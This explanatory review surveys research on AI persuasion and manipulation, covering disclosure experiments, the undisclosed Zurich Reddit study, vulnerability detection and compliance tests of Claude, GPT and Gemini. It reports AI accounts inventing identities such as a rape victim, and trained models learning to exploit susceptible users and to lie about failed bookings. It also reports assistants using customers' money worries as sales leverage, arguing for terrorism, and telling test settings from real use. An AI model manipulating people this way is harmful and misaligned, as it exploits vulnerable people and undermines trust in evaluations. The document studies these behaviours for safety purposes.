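Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Of the people who saw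 the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference.

These messages relied on evidence, which is equally valid whoever presents it. A label might matter more for a message that depends on its author, such as a soldier's account of comradeship. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a larger penalty for appeals that sound more human. Even with these messages, older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

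Some earlier experiments found that AI labels had negative effects, but mostly on how people rated the source. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged an AI adviser less competent than a human but were just as willing to use its advice.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two disclosures in live conversations and measured what people believed afterwards. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the largest experiment on AI persuasion. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its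 method, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 points with a label saying that the speaker was an AI, and 6.3 points when people also saw the AI's instructions. The label alone added almost no information, since at least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI. The instructions showed what the AI was trying to do, which people hadn't known.

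This is the best evidence that disclosure can change how far people are persuaded, not just what they think of the persuader. But people may have reacted mainly to the order to hide the aim, which an honest campaign wouldn't have given. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so they can't say which part mattered. They also required everyone to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas a real voter who read those instructions could close the window. On the other hand, the effect might wear off if people saw such notices every day.

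The chatbot also had no profile of the people it talked to, so the experiment tested disclosure of persuasion, not of tailoring. The 19-year-old can already guess what an army recruiter wants, so stating that aim would probably change little. A line such as "a friend of yours told me you'd lost your job and that loyalty matters to you" would be more informative than "written with AI". It would probably get fewer replies, but none of these experiments tested such a line.

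Disclosure that makes people harder to persuade doesn't always protect them. If a clinic tells a smoker exactly how it chose its arguments and she then ignores good advice, the clinic has respected her but hasn't helped her health. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much people changed their views, not whether they had good reason to. Some caution was sensible in their experiment, because asking a model for as many facts as possible can make it less accurate, but people might have discounted a perfectly accurate chatbot just as much.

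### The r/changemyview experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules, quoted in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), require posters to hold the view and be open to changing it. A poster whose mind changes awards a "delta" to the reply that changed it. Posters are therefore asking strangers to persuade them, much as the 41-year-old father in OpenAI's example asks ChatGPT.

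Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly replied to these posts with AI-written comments. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalized replies also used another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Each time, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge chose which one to post.

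Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%. Profiling people from their posting history therefore added about one percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. The researchers emphasised that human replies earned deltas only about 3% of the time. That comparison is less reliable, because they didn't assign posts to humans at random and they excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because these were later deleted.

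The AI accounts also invented identities and personal experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience of its own in 43% of them and mentioned somebody else's identity in 46%. The second category includes passing references to groups such as teenagers or American tourists, so it doesn't measure how many comments were tailored to the poster.

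The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators told the forum's members in late April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, but not ones who manipulated members without asking. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media reported that the company also made formal legal demands.

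The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging", and gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and obey Reddit's rules. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and it declined to stop publication. Its position later shifted, and it told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible, not the university, because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. It also promised to make its reviews stricter and to consult online communities before future experiments.

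The researchers offered several defences:

- People on the forum had asked for arguments against their views.
- Revealing the AI would have made the study impossible.
- A researcher read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.
- The danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

They later apologised in full and decided not to publish.

The third defence is weaker than it looks. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* quotes the researchers' plan, which allowed the check to take place "before or shortly after" a comment appeared. A poster could therefore have read a harmful comment before any researcher did.

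The first defence is worth taking seriously because someone who posts on r/changemyview has chosen the topic and the time, expects opposition and can stop replying. The 19-year-old, by contrast, hasn't asked anyone for a reason to enlist. If the forum allowed AIs, a generic argument from an openly labelled AI would be close to what these posters wanted.

Asking to be persuaded doesn't mean consenting to every means of persuasion. The posters asked for arguments on a forum that banned undisclosed AI, and they didn't ask anyone to go through their last 100 posts or make up a story about a sexual assault.

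The second defence comes close to admitting that people wouldn't have agreed, or would have behaved differently if they had known. But people can consent to the risks of a study even if the researchers mislead them about its purpose, as Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. The Zurich researchers could have looked for volunteers willing to receive occasional AI replies over several months, without saying which replies these would be. Such volunteers might not have been typical of the forum, but they would have chosen to take part.

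The researchers told one of the models that the users "have provided informed consent" and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. The claim about consent was false, and an AI assistant that takes a user's word for the target's consent can be misled in the same way.

Disclosing that an account is a bot doesn't amount to getting consent for an experiment. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave awards to Reddit users from accounts that included openly declared bots. They didn't ask the recipients for informed consent because they wanted the situation to be realistic. Recipients could therefore know they were dealing with a bot without knowing they were part of an experiment, though giving someone an award is much less harmful than arguing with them under a false identity.

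### What people find acceptable

Before their experiment on disclosure, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied how people judge a campaign's outreach before any conversation takes place. They asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them. Its aim was either to inform or to persuade them, and it would use either a human or a chatbot. The table gives the average effect of each change on a seven-point scale.

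| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid the campaign in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
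| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that AI and persuasion together were no worse than the sum of their separate effects, contrary to their prediction. In the US the two effects roughly added up, and in the UK the combined effect was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures. People still liked the combination least. By these estimates, a chatbot that openly set out to persuade was about 1.1 points less acceptable in both countries than a human who only wanted to inform.

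People's willingness to take part barely changed, so a campaign that tracked only how many people talked to its chatbot would miss the damage to its reputation. However, participants were judging a description, and always of a campaign they disagreed with on an issue they cared about. They might object less to a chatbot from their own side, or to one discussing an issue that mattered less to them.

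The experiment also didn't mention tailoring. Other surveys suggest that people's views of tailoring depend on the data behind it. *Boosting the Detection of Microtargeted Advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2020) reports that people reject advertising personalized to their political views, sexual orientation or personality. Carrella and colleagues cite research showing that people object more to data a company inferred or collected by tracking them across websites than to data they provided themselves. By that standard, the box the 19-year-old ticked at a recruiting stall is a better basis for a message than a friend's tip about the lost job.

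In a survey of Germany, Great Britain and the United States, Kozyreva and colleagues found that people accepted personalized services more readily than the collection and use of data that those services need. Perhaps they hadn't thought about where the personalization came from, or they wanted the benefits but resented giving up their data. Someone who says they like personalized messages hasn't necessarily agreed to the collection and use of data needed to write them. The survey compared kinds of data and content, so we can't tell from it whether people would let a charity use information that they would deny to an army.

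Public disapproval alone doesn't make a practice wrong. Participants also disliked openly persuasive outreach by humans, so a rule against whatever they found less acceptable would stop volunteers from arguing for a cause door to door. Many people once objected to campaigners for women's suffrage. If a company let its assistant help only with persuasion that most people liked, unpopular minorities would lose that help first.

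Disapproval in surveys is still evidence of how people would answer if asked for consent. Senders who write to strangers often have to assume consent, which is harder to defend when surveys show that most people object to the kind of data the sender has used. Both approval and disapproval are weaker evidence about any one person. Even if most people were happy for army recruiters to keep private notes on them, a recruiter wouldn't know whether a particular 19-year-old was. In OpenAI's survey, participants favoured letting the model write tailored political content, but they were judging an assistant's answers to its users, and might have felt differently about receiving the content.

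## Evidence on vulnerable targets

Vulnerability can mean that a person is easier to persuade, or that being persuaded would harm them more. The 19-year-old who has just lost a wage can hardly afford a monthly donation, even if they are as hard to convince as anyone else. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act and the British fundraising code protect people partly because of what they stand to lose, and establishing that doesn't require a persuasion experiment. But a rule that treats some people as easier to persuade should be based on evidence that they are, and an assistant applying the rule has to be able to recognise them.

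### Who is easier to persuade?

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 students with 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. They then read aloud ChatGPT's arguments against their answer and judged again.

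In the switch case, 39% of the older group and 23% of the students reversed their judgement, compared with 41% and 32% in the footbridge case. Chance could plausibly explain the overall age difference (p = 0.08). The older group did move further along the rating scale than the students in the switch case, but not in the footbridge case. Within the older group, people with lower scores on cognitive tests reversed more often, but only in the footbridge case.

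The study was too small to establish whether age affects reversals. By the researchers' estimate, it could reliably detect only effects that multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 3.45 or more, and the observed age differences multiplied the odds by roughly 2.1 and 1.4. Age was also confounded with experience, since 84% of the students had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the older group. Trust in AI and past use of it didn't predict reversals, but finding the question difficult did, which seems reasonable because neither dilemma has an agreed answer. No participant reported a history of dementia, so the results don't cover the older people with the strongest claim to protection.

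Research on scams doesn't fill the gap. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers. Some clicked, but without younger participants the study can't show whether younger people would have clicked less. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about scammers who use AI to imitate a grandchild's voice or face. Participants often relied on people they trusted to help them spot a scam. If that help works, living alone may matter more than being old, but focus groups can't measure who is more likely to be deceived.

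Prior opinion makes a clearer difference, although disagreeing with the sender does not in itself make someone vulnerable. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive AI combinations moved people who initially disagreed much further than the average participant. This is partly because someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale can rise 80 points, while someone who starts at 80 can rise only 20.

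The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI protects people from being persuaded by it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI trusted the chatbot's competence less, but their knowledge wasn't associated with how their confidence shifted after the conversation (p = 0.219). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a small amount of teaching about AI gave people some protection. Both results could be true if what people already know about AI rarely includes how it persuades.

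Susceptibility may not be a single trait. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India make decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements after talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading information cards. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, but not in a consistent direction. On policy and food supplements, Indian participants were more likely to commit money but less likely to become more convinced of their view. Who seemed easy to influence therefore depended on whether beliefs or spending were measured.

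Experiments provide little evidence about loneliness and distress, which recruiters for extremist groups look for. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups to future research. The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation risked distorting their beliefs or involved them handing moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI.

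We would expect this pattern if distressed people were easier to influence, but it doesn't prove that they are. The same model rated the user's vulnerability and the risk from the same transcript, so a generally worrying conversation may have scored high on both. People in a crisis may also bring the kinds of problems that would lead anyone to ask to be told what to do.

### What a model can infer about a person

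People reveal more than they intend to. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, now an old model, could infer people's party from their posts. It used 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users. It assigned each Reddit user a party based on the partisan forum where other members liked their comments. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model's guesses were right with how many of each party's supporters it found. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

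| What the model read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on subjects other than politics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Posts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Posts about religion were nearly as revealing as posts about politics on Debate.org (0.742), while posts about sport, music and fashion revealed less. Some useful clues were names that have become politically charged, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

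A campaign would get worse results with the general public than the study did, because the study left out everyone who supports neither party. But GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the single texts it was most confident about, and no better than chance on those it was least confident about, so a manipulator can choose to write only to the people the model is confident about. The same inference is less useful to an assistant trying to protect people, because it can't skip the doubtful cases.

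Distress is harder to check than party, because there is no register to check it against. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). This is a weak test, because a program that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of the truth for everyone except the severe cases, which matter most. Neither study tested how well a model can guess someone's age.

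Even with an accurate detector, an assistant would have to profile people to protect them. It would have to look for signs of grief, debt or loneliness in conversations about other things, and many people would object to that more than to a persuasive message. When drafting a message for a user, it would be profiling an absent recipient based on a description from someone who wants something from them. If it then refused and explained that the recipient seemed isolated and recently bereaved, it would give the user a better profile than they had before.

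### Exploiting weakness without being told to

In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how a model could learn to single out susceptible people without anyone intending it (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to return to a harmful habit. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise this 2% from their background and encourage them to resume the habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

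The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but made things worse in a flight-booking task, where the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the problem because the model behaved well with almost everyone.

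These users were simulated, and the researchers chose what they would reward. But real users seem to provide some of the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. This doesn't show that any company has trained a model to target vulnerable users, but a company that trained on approval alone would have reason to worry that its model might learn to do so.

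By late 2026, researchers had found similar targeting in models that they hadn't trained for it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and collected 619,600 replies about everyday decisions. In some conditions, the company's hidden instructions told the assistant to get the customer to choose a particular option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. The instructions did not tell it to exploit anything.

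In one example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when it was given one, it strongly recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

Jiang and colleagues measured targeting by comparing each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models, a plainly stated goal increased how often the model used the customer's situation as leverage, and the increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. It was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who said money was not an issue. These differences rose to 11.6 and 15.8 percentage points when the instructions also offered the model 100 points for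 success and told it to consider the customer's fears.

Models did not treat every weakness this way. They used a customer's lack of knowledge to persuade slightly less often than they used its opposite, and having nobody to talk to made no difference overall. When models did exploit isolation, they most often offered to be the one the customer could rely on, much as extremist recruiters do.

The models also varied widely. Twelve of the 15 used distress or money worries to push the company's option. The newest Gemini model tested showed effects of about 20 points for both distress and money worries. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to use money to persuade customers who were short of it, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the company's option. Giving a model a sales goal therefore doesn't inevitably lead it to exploit weakness.

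The customers in this study were invented, and each exchange lasted one reply. *CogManip* (2026) tests models for 15 manipulation strategies in longer conversations, but it also uses simulated users with built-in psychological weaknesses. It acknowledges that they may not resist or waver as real people do. Akbulut and colleagues used real people. When they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal on a policy question and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear. The share rose to 30.3% when they told it to manipulate. The extra cues often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

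### Manipulative wording and changed beliefs

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked more closely at whether manipulative language predicts how much people's views shift. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In most conditions, the model had a hidden aim, which was either benign or harmful, such as making the person depend on it. In some versions, it also used the person's values and personality.

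The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were twice as high when the model had a harmful aim. This is better evidence of harm than the average change in belief, which was 15.7 points on a 100-point scale. That average doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because it includes the honest conversations and counts movement in either direction.

Shen and colleagues then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion to the conversations. Only one score, an overall rating of persuasiveness, was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was only 0.14. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final belief from the conversation, with correlations between predicted and actual change of 0.38 to 0.46. But GPT-4o, the best of them, was wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for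 predicting that nobody would change. Two of the four models did slightly worse than that baseline.

Adding people's age, income, personality and moral values hardly improved the models' predictions. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only one of the four models improved noticeably. So even a detailed profile doesn't reliably show who will be easy to persuade. Recent events such as a bereavement or a lost job might be more informative, but the profiles didn't include them.

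### A detector applied to a million users

Suppose an assistant has a million users and 1% of them, 10,000 people, are vulnerable in a way that should change how it treats them. Suppose also that a detector recognises 85% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and a real detector would probably make more errors.

The detector finds 8,500 vulnerable people and misses 1,500. It also flags 49,500 people who aren't vulnerable, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The table also shows results for a more cautious detector, and for the rate of one in 300 that Sharma and colleagues found for severe vulnerability, although they counted conversations, not people.

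| Vulnerable users | Detector | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Finds 85%, wrongly flags 5% | 8,500 | 1,500 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | Finds 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 38% |
| 1 in 300 | Finds 85%, wrongly flags 5% | 2,833 | 500 | 49,833 | 5% |

Whether these errors are tolerable depends on what a flag does. If it only adds "there's no hurry to decide" to a reply, each of the 49,500 people loses a second. But if the assistant refuses to discuss politics or money with them, it treats competent adults as if they couldn't look after themselves, probably without their knowing why. The chance of being wrongly flagged also grows with use. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of conversations would flag 79% of ordinary users at least once in 30 conversations.

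### Alternatives to detection

Age checks replace a guess about someone's state of mind with a fact. They suit rules about children, but they require everyone to prove their age, and the evidence doesn't support an upper age limit. In the drafting case, they check the user rather than the target. A 45-year-old recruiter would pass, and the assistant would still have only the recruiter's word for the target's age. The 19-year-old would also pass an age check.

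A ban on exploiting a user's weaknesses applies to the message, so the assistant doesn't need a hidden profile of the user. It only has to check how its draft uses what the user has told it. Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this by training small programs to distinguish sales replies that exploited the customer's situation from other sales replies. The best program was right 83% of the time when it saw both the customer's message and the reply, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models that were simply asked to make the distinction were right at most 62% of the time, so telling an assistant to check its own drafts may not be enough.

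The trained programs missed more of the exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to other customers, perhaps because sympathetic and exploitative replies share many of the same words. They also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. Mistakes matter less in checking replies than in profiling people, though, since the assistant can rewrite a sentence without deciding that anyone is incapable.

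The ban needs careful wording. Jiang and colleagues count a reply as exploitative if it gives the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option. That definition works in their study, where the option is always one the model wouldn't have recommended. As a general rule, it would stop a recruiter from hinting to someone who has lost a job that nobody else will hire them now, but it would also stop the recruiter from offering them paid training because they lost it. The ban should cover only the hint. It still wouldn't cover the recruiter's late-night message, which doesn't mention the lost job.

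The remaining option is to give everyone the protection that vulnerable people need. An assistant could refuse to invent deadlines for any sender and state the length of service in every recruiting message. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects to uniform treatment in general, arguing that a model built for the average user suits hardly anyone. Gârbacea wants models to adapt to each person's expertise, urgency and emotional state, within safety limits that are the same for everyone.

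That still allows strict defaults, provided they count as safety limits. The assistant can vary a message's tone with the reader but always include the length of service. But adapting to someone's emotional state requires the same inference that a manipulator would want. A fixed default avoids that inference, though it gives confident people some cautions they don't need. The 19-year-old would learn how long they'd have to serve even if nobody had noticed that they were upset.

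## Tests and incident reports on what assistants do when asked

A written rule protects the 19-year-old only if the assistant follows it. Evidence on whether assistants do comes mainly from two sources. Companies and outside researchers send models test requests and grade the answers, and companies sometimes report misuse they have found among their own customers.

### How compliance tests work

The simplest test gives the assistant single requests, some that break a rule and some that are legitimate but on the same subject. One prompt might ask for a fake notice that polling day has moved, and another for a true reminder of when it is. Without the legitimate prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. But someone has to decide in advance which prompts are harmful, so the test works best for clear cases. It works less well for the recruiter's loyalty message and late-night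 message, which have the same wording, because a prompt that asked only for that wording would have no correct label.

In a multi-turn test, another model usually plays a user who starts with an innocent request and asks for a little more each time. This can catch an assistant that judges each request separately without considering where the requests lead. The simulated user may behave differently from a real one, and the messages are never sent to the people they are meant to persuade.

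Both kinds of test need a grader, usually a language model with written instructions. Researchers can compare its grades with people's, but the grader has only the text, so it can't verify a claim about the target's consent any better than the assistant can.

An assistant that behaves well in a test also may not do so with real customers. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

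### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic first tested them on 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one.

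Anthropic then simulated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake personas, invented content or deceptive amplification. In these multi-turn conversations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. The scores may be lower than in the earlier test because a harmful plan is harder to recognise in pieces, but the requests also differed, so comparing the two tests can't show whether that was the cause.

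For the first time, Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic thinks even these models would need substantial human direction.

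A later test comes closer to tailored persuasion. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced 12 multi-turn scenarios, including psychographic voter targeting. Simulated users pursued each scenario in ten conversations. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the conversations, and other recent Claude models scored between 87% and 93%.

That overall score doesn't show how well Opus 5 handles voter targeting. Opus 5 must have failed in about 11 conversations, and the score would be the same whether those failures were spread evenly over all 12 scenarios or included all ten conversations about voter targeting.

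The July card also describes a harder test of autonomous campaigns, set on simulated social media platforms that ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario, the model had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional, culturally tailored messages. A version of Opus 5 with reduced harmlessness training scored a median of 26 out of 32 at the highest difficulty, while the finished model refused.

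Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this test's result as inconclusive. The version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now do too well on it for the score to be informative, and it used simulated targets instead of people. A high score is evidence that a model can manage accounts and keep posting, but not that anyone would believe the posts.

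In the September card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Anthropic wasn't testing persuasion in particular, but the finding matters for the sender and consent tests because a recruiter who says "he signed up for personalized messages" is making much the same kind of claim.

Anthropic also tests whether Claude favours one political side, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that present opposing views. When asked for persuasive essays, Opus 4.8 was more likely than Opus 5 to write a fuller essay for one side or to attach disclaimers to only one. This bias is hard for users to notice because a campaigner who gets the weaker essay doesn't see the stronger one.

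### An audit of OpenAI's political rule

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the published behaviour guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model wrote the test prompts, 20 were kept for each rule, and language models judged the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 76% or 79% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures). It scored below its average on the rule against manipulating political views, although OpenAI's models were comparatively good at presenting a range of political opinions.

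This is some evidence that a strict written rule doesn't guarantee strict behaviour, but it has weaknesses. With 20 prompts per rule, a single answer changes a score by five percentage points. The researchers also chose prompts to produce both good and bad answers, so the scores aren't failure rates for ordinary users.

The judges also sometimes read rules too literally. They marked answers as violations for explaining how to resuscitate an unconscious swimmer, because OpenAI's rule told the model to give only generic advice. A judge that read the political rule this literally might object to a balanced answer merely because it mentioned the user's age. The three people who labelled a sample of answers agreed little more than chance would predict, so human judgements weren't a firm standard either.

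GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so the audit can't show how ChatGPT would respond today to a request for a letter to John.

### Would a model argue for terrorism?

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would try to persuade someone of something harmful, whether or not they succeeded. They instructed each model to persuade a simulated person of one of 600 statements. These included harmless facts and opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, and 100 statements that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as ones encouraging mass murder or human trafficking. The simulated person strongly disagreed and explained why, so this is a speaking case in which the model could tailor its arguments to that person's reasons.

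GPT-4o tried to persuade the person on 59 of the 100 harmful topics. When the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. Apparently the companies had trained these models to recognise a request for help with a crime much better than a request to talk someone into committing one.

The exact rates depend partly on the grader. Its ratings matched those of most human raters on 84% of sampled messages, but on only 77% of those about harmful topics. With other graders and another model playing the simulated person, GPT-4o tried to persuade on 56% to 74% of harmful topics.

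FAR.AI, which ran the test, told the companies about the results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But in February, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the improvement hadn't lasted at every company.

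| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (an earlier version) | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | Below 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly all |

Gemini 3 Pro's rate ranged from about 25% to 90%, depending on how much reasoning it did before answering. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash made fewer attempts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the table doesn't describe their current assistants. But it does show that a company can get the rate close to zero, and that a newer model can be worse than the one it replaces.

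GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. In a student project from early 2026, Begmuratov gave 100 conspiracy theories to four open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The models tried to persuade in 85% to 100% of cases.

These results are only partly reassuring about extremist recruiters. The harm is explicit in the test's statements, so a model can recognise it immediately. The group in our example would ask for a friendly text inviting a 19-year-old to meet some people who stick by each other, and a model that scored 0% on this test might still write it.

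### Manipulative methods and their effects

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro, by Akbulut and colleagues, measures the process of manipulation separately from its outcome. The researchers measured the process by counting replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They measured the outcome by checking whether people changed their beliefs and whether they acted on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

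About a third of the participants talked to a model that had instructions to manipulate them. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the rest read cards arguing for one side.

In the policy conversations, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but did not detectably change what people believed or did. Both versions of the model did better than the cards on most measures. The model was most effective in finance and least in health, where the version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did.

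People changed their beliefs more often when the model maligned a group or made them doubt their surroundings, but not when it appealed to fear or guilt. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

A company therefore can't estimate its model's harm well by counting cues alone, but if it measures only outcomes, it has no reason to object to a guilt trip that fails. The right measure depends on why manipulation is wrong. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act depends largely on outcomes. If manipulation wrongs the target even when it fails, as many philosophers think, the process matters in itself. The process is also easier to check before a model is released.

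Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini talking to people directly and didn't examine people using it to write manipulative messages for others. Anthropic's election prompts cover some drafting, but none of these tests separately scores a tailored letter from an army recruiter or a charity to one named person.

### What gave real operations away

In August 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian influence operation. It had used them to write articles and short comments, some about both candidates in the US presidential election, and published these through social media accounts and websites posing as progressive and conservative news outlets. Most of the social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI's investigation drew on a report by Microsoft, which had already identified the operation as Storm-2035. The evidence therefore came from the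 operation's websites and accounts, and a request for a conservative article about a candidate would have looked ordinary by itself.

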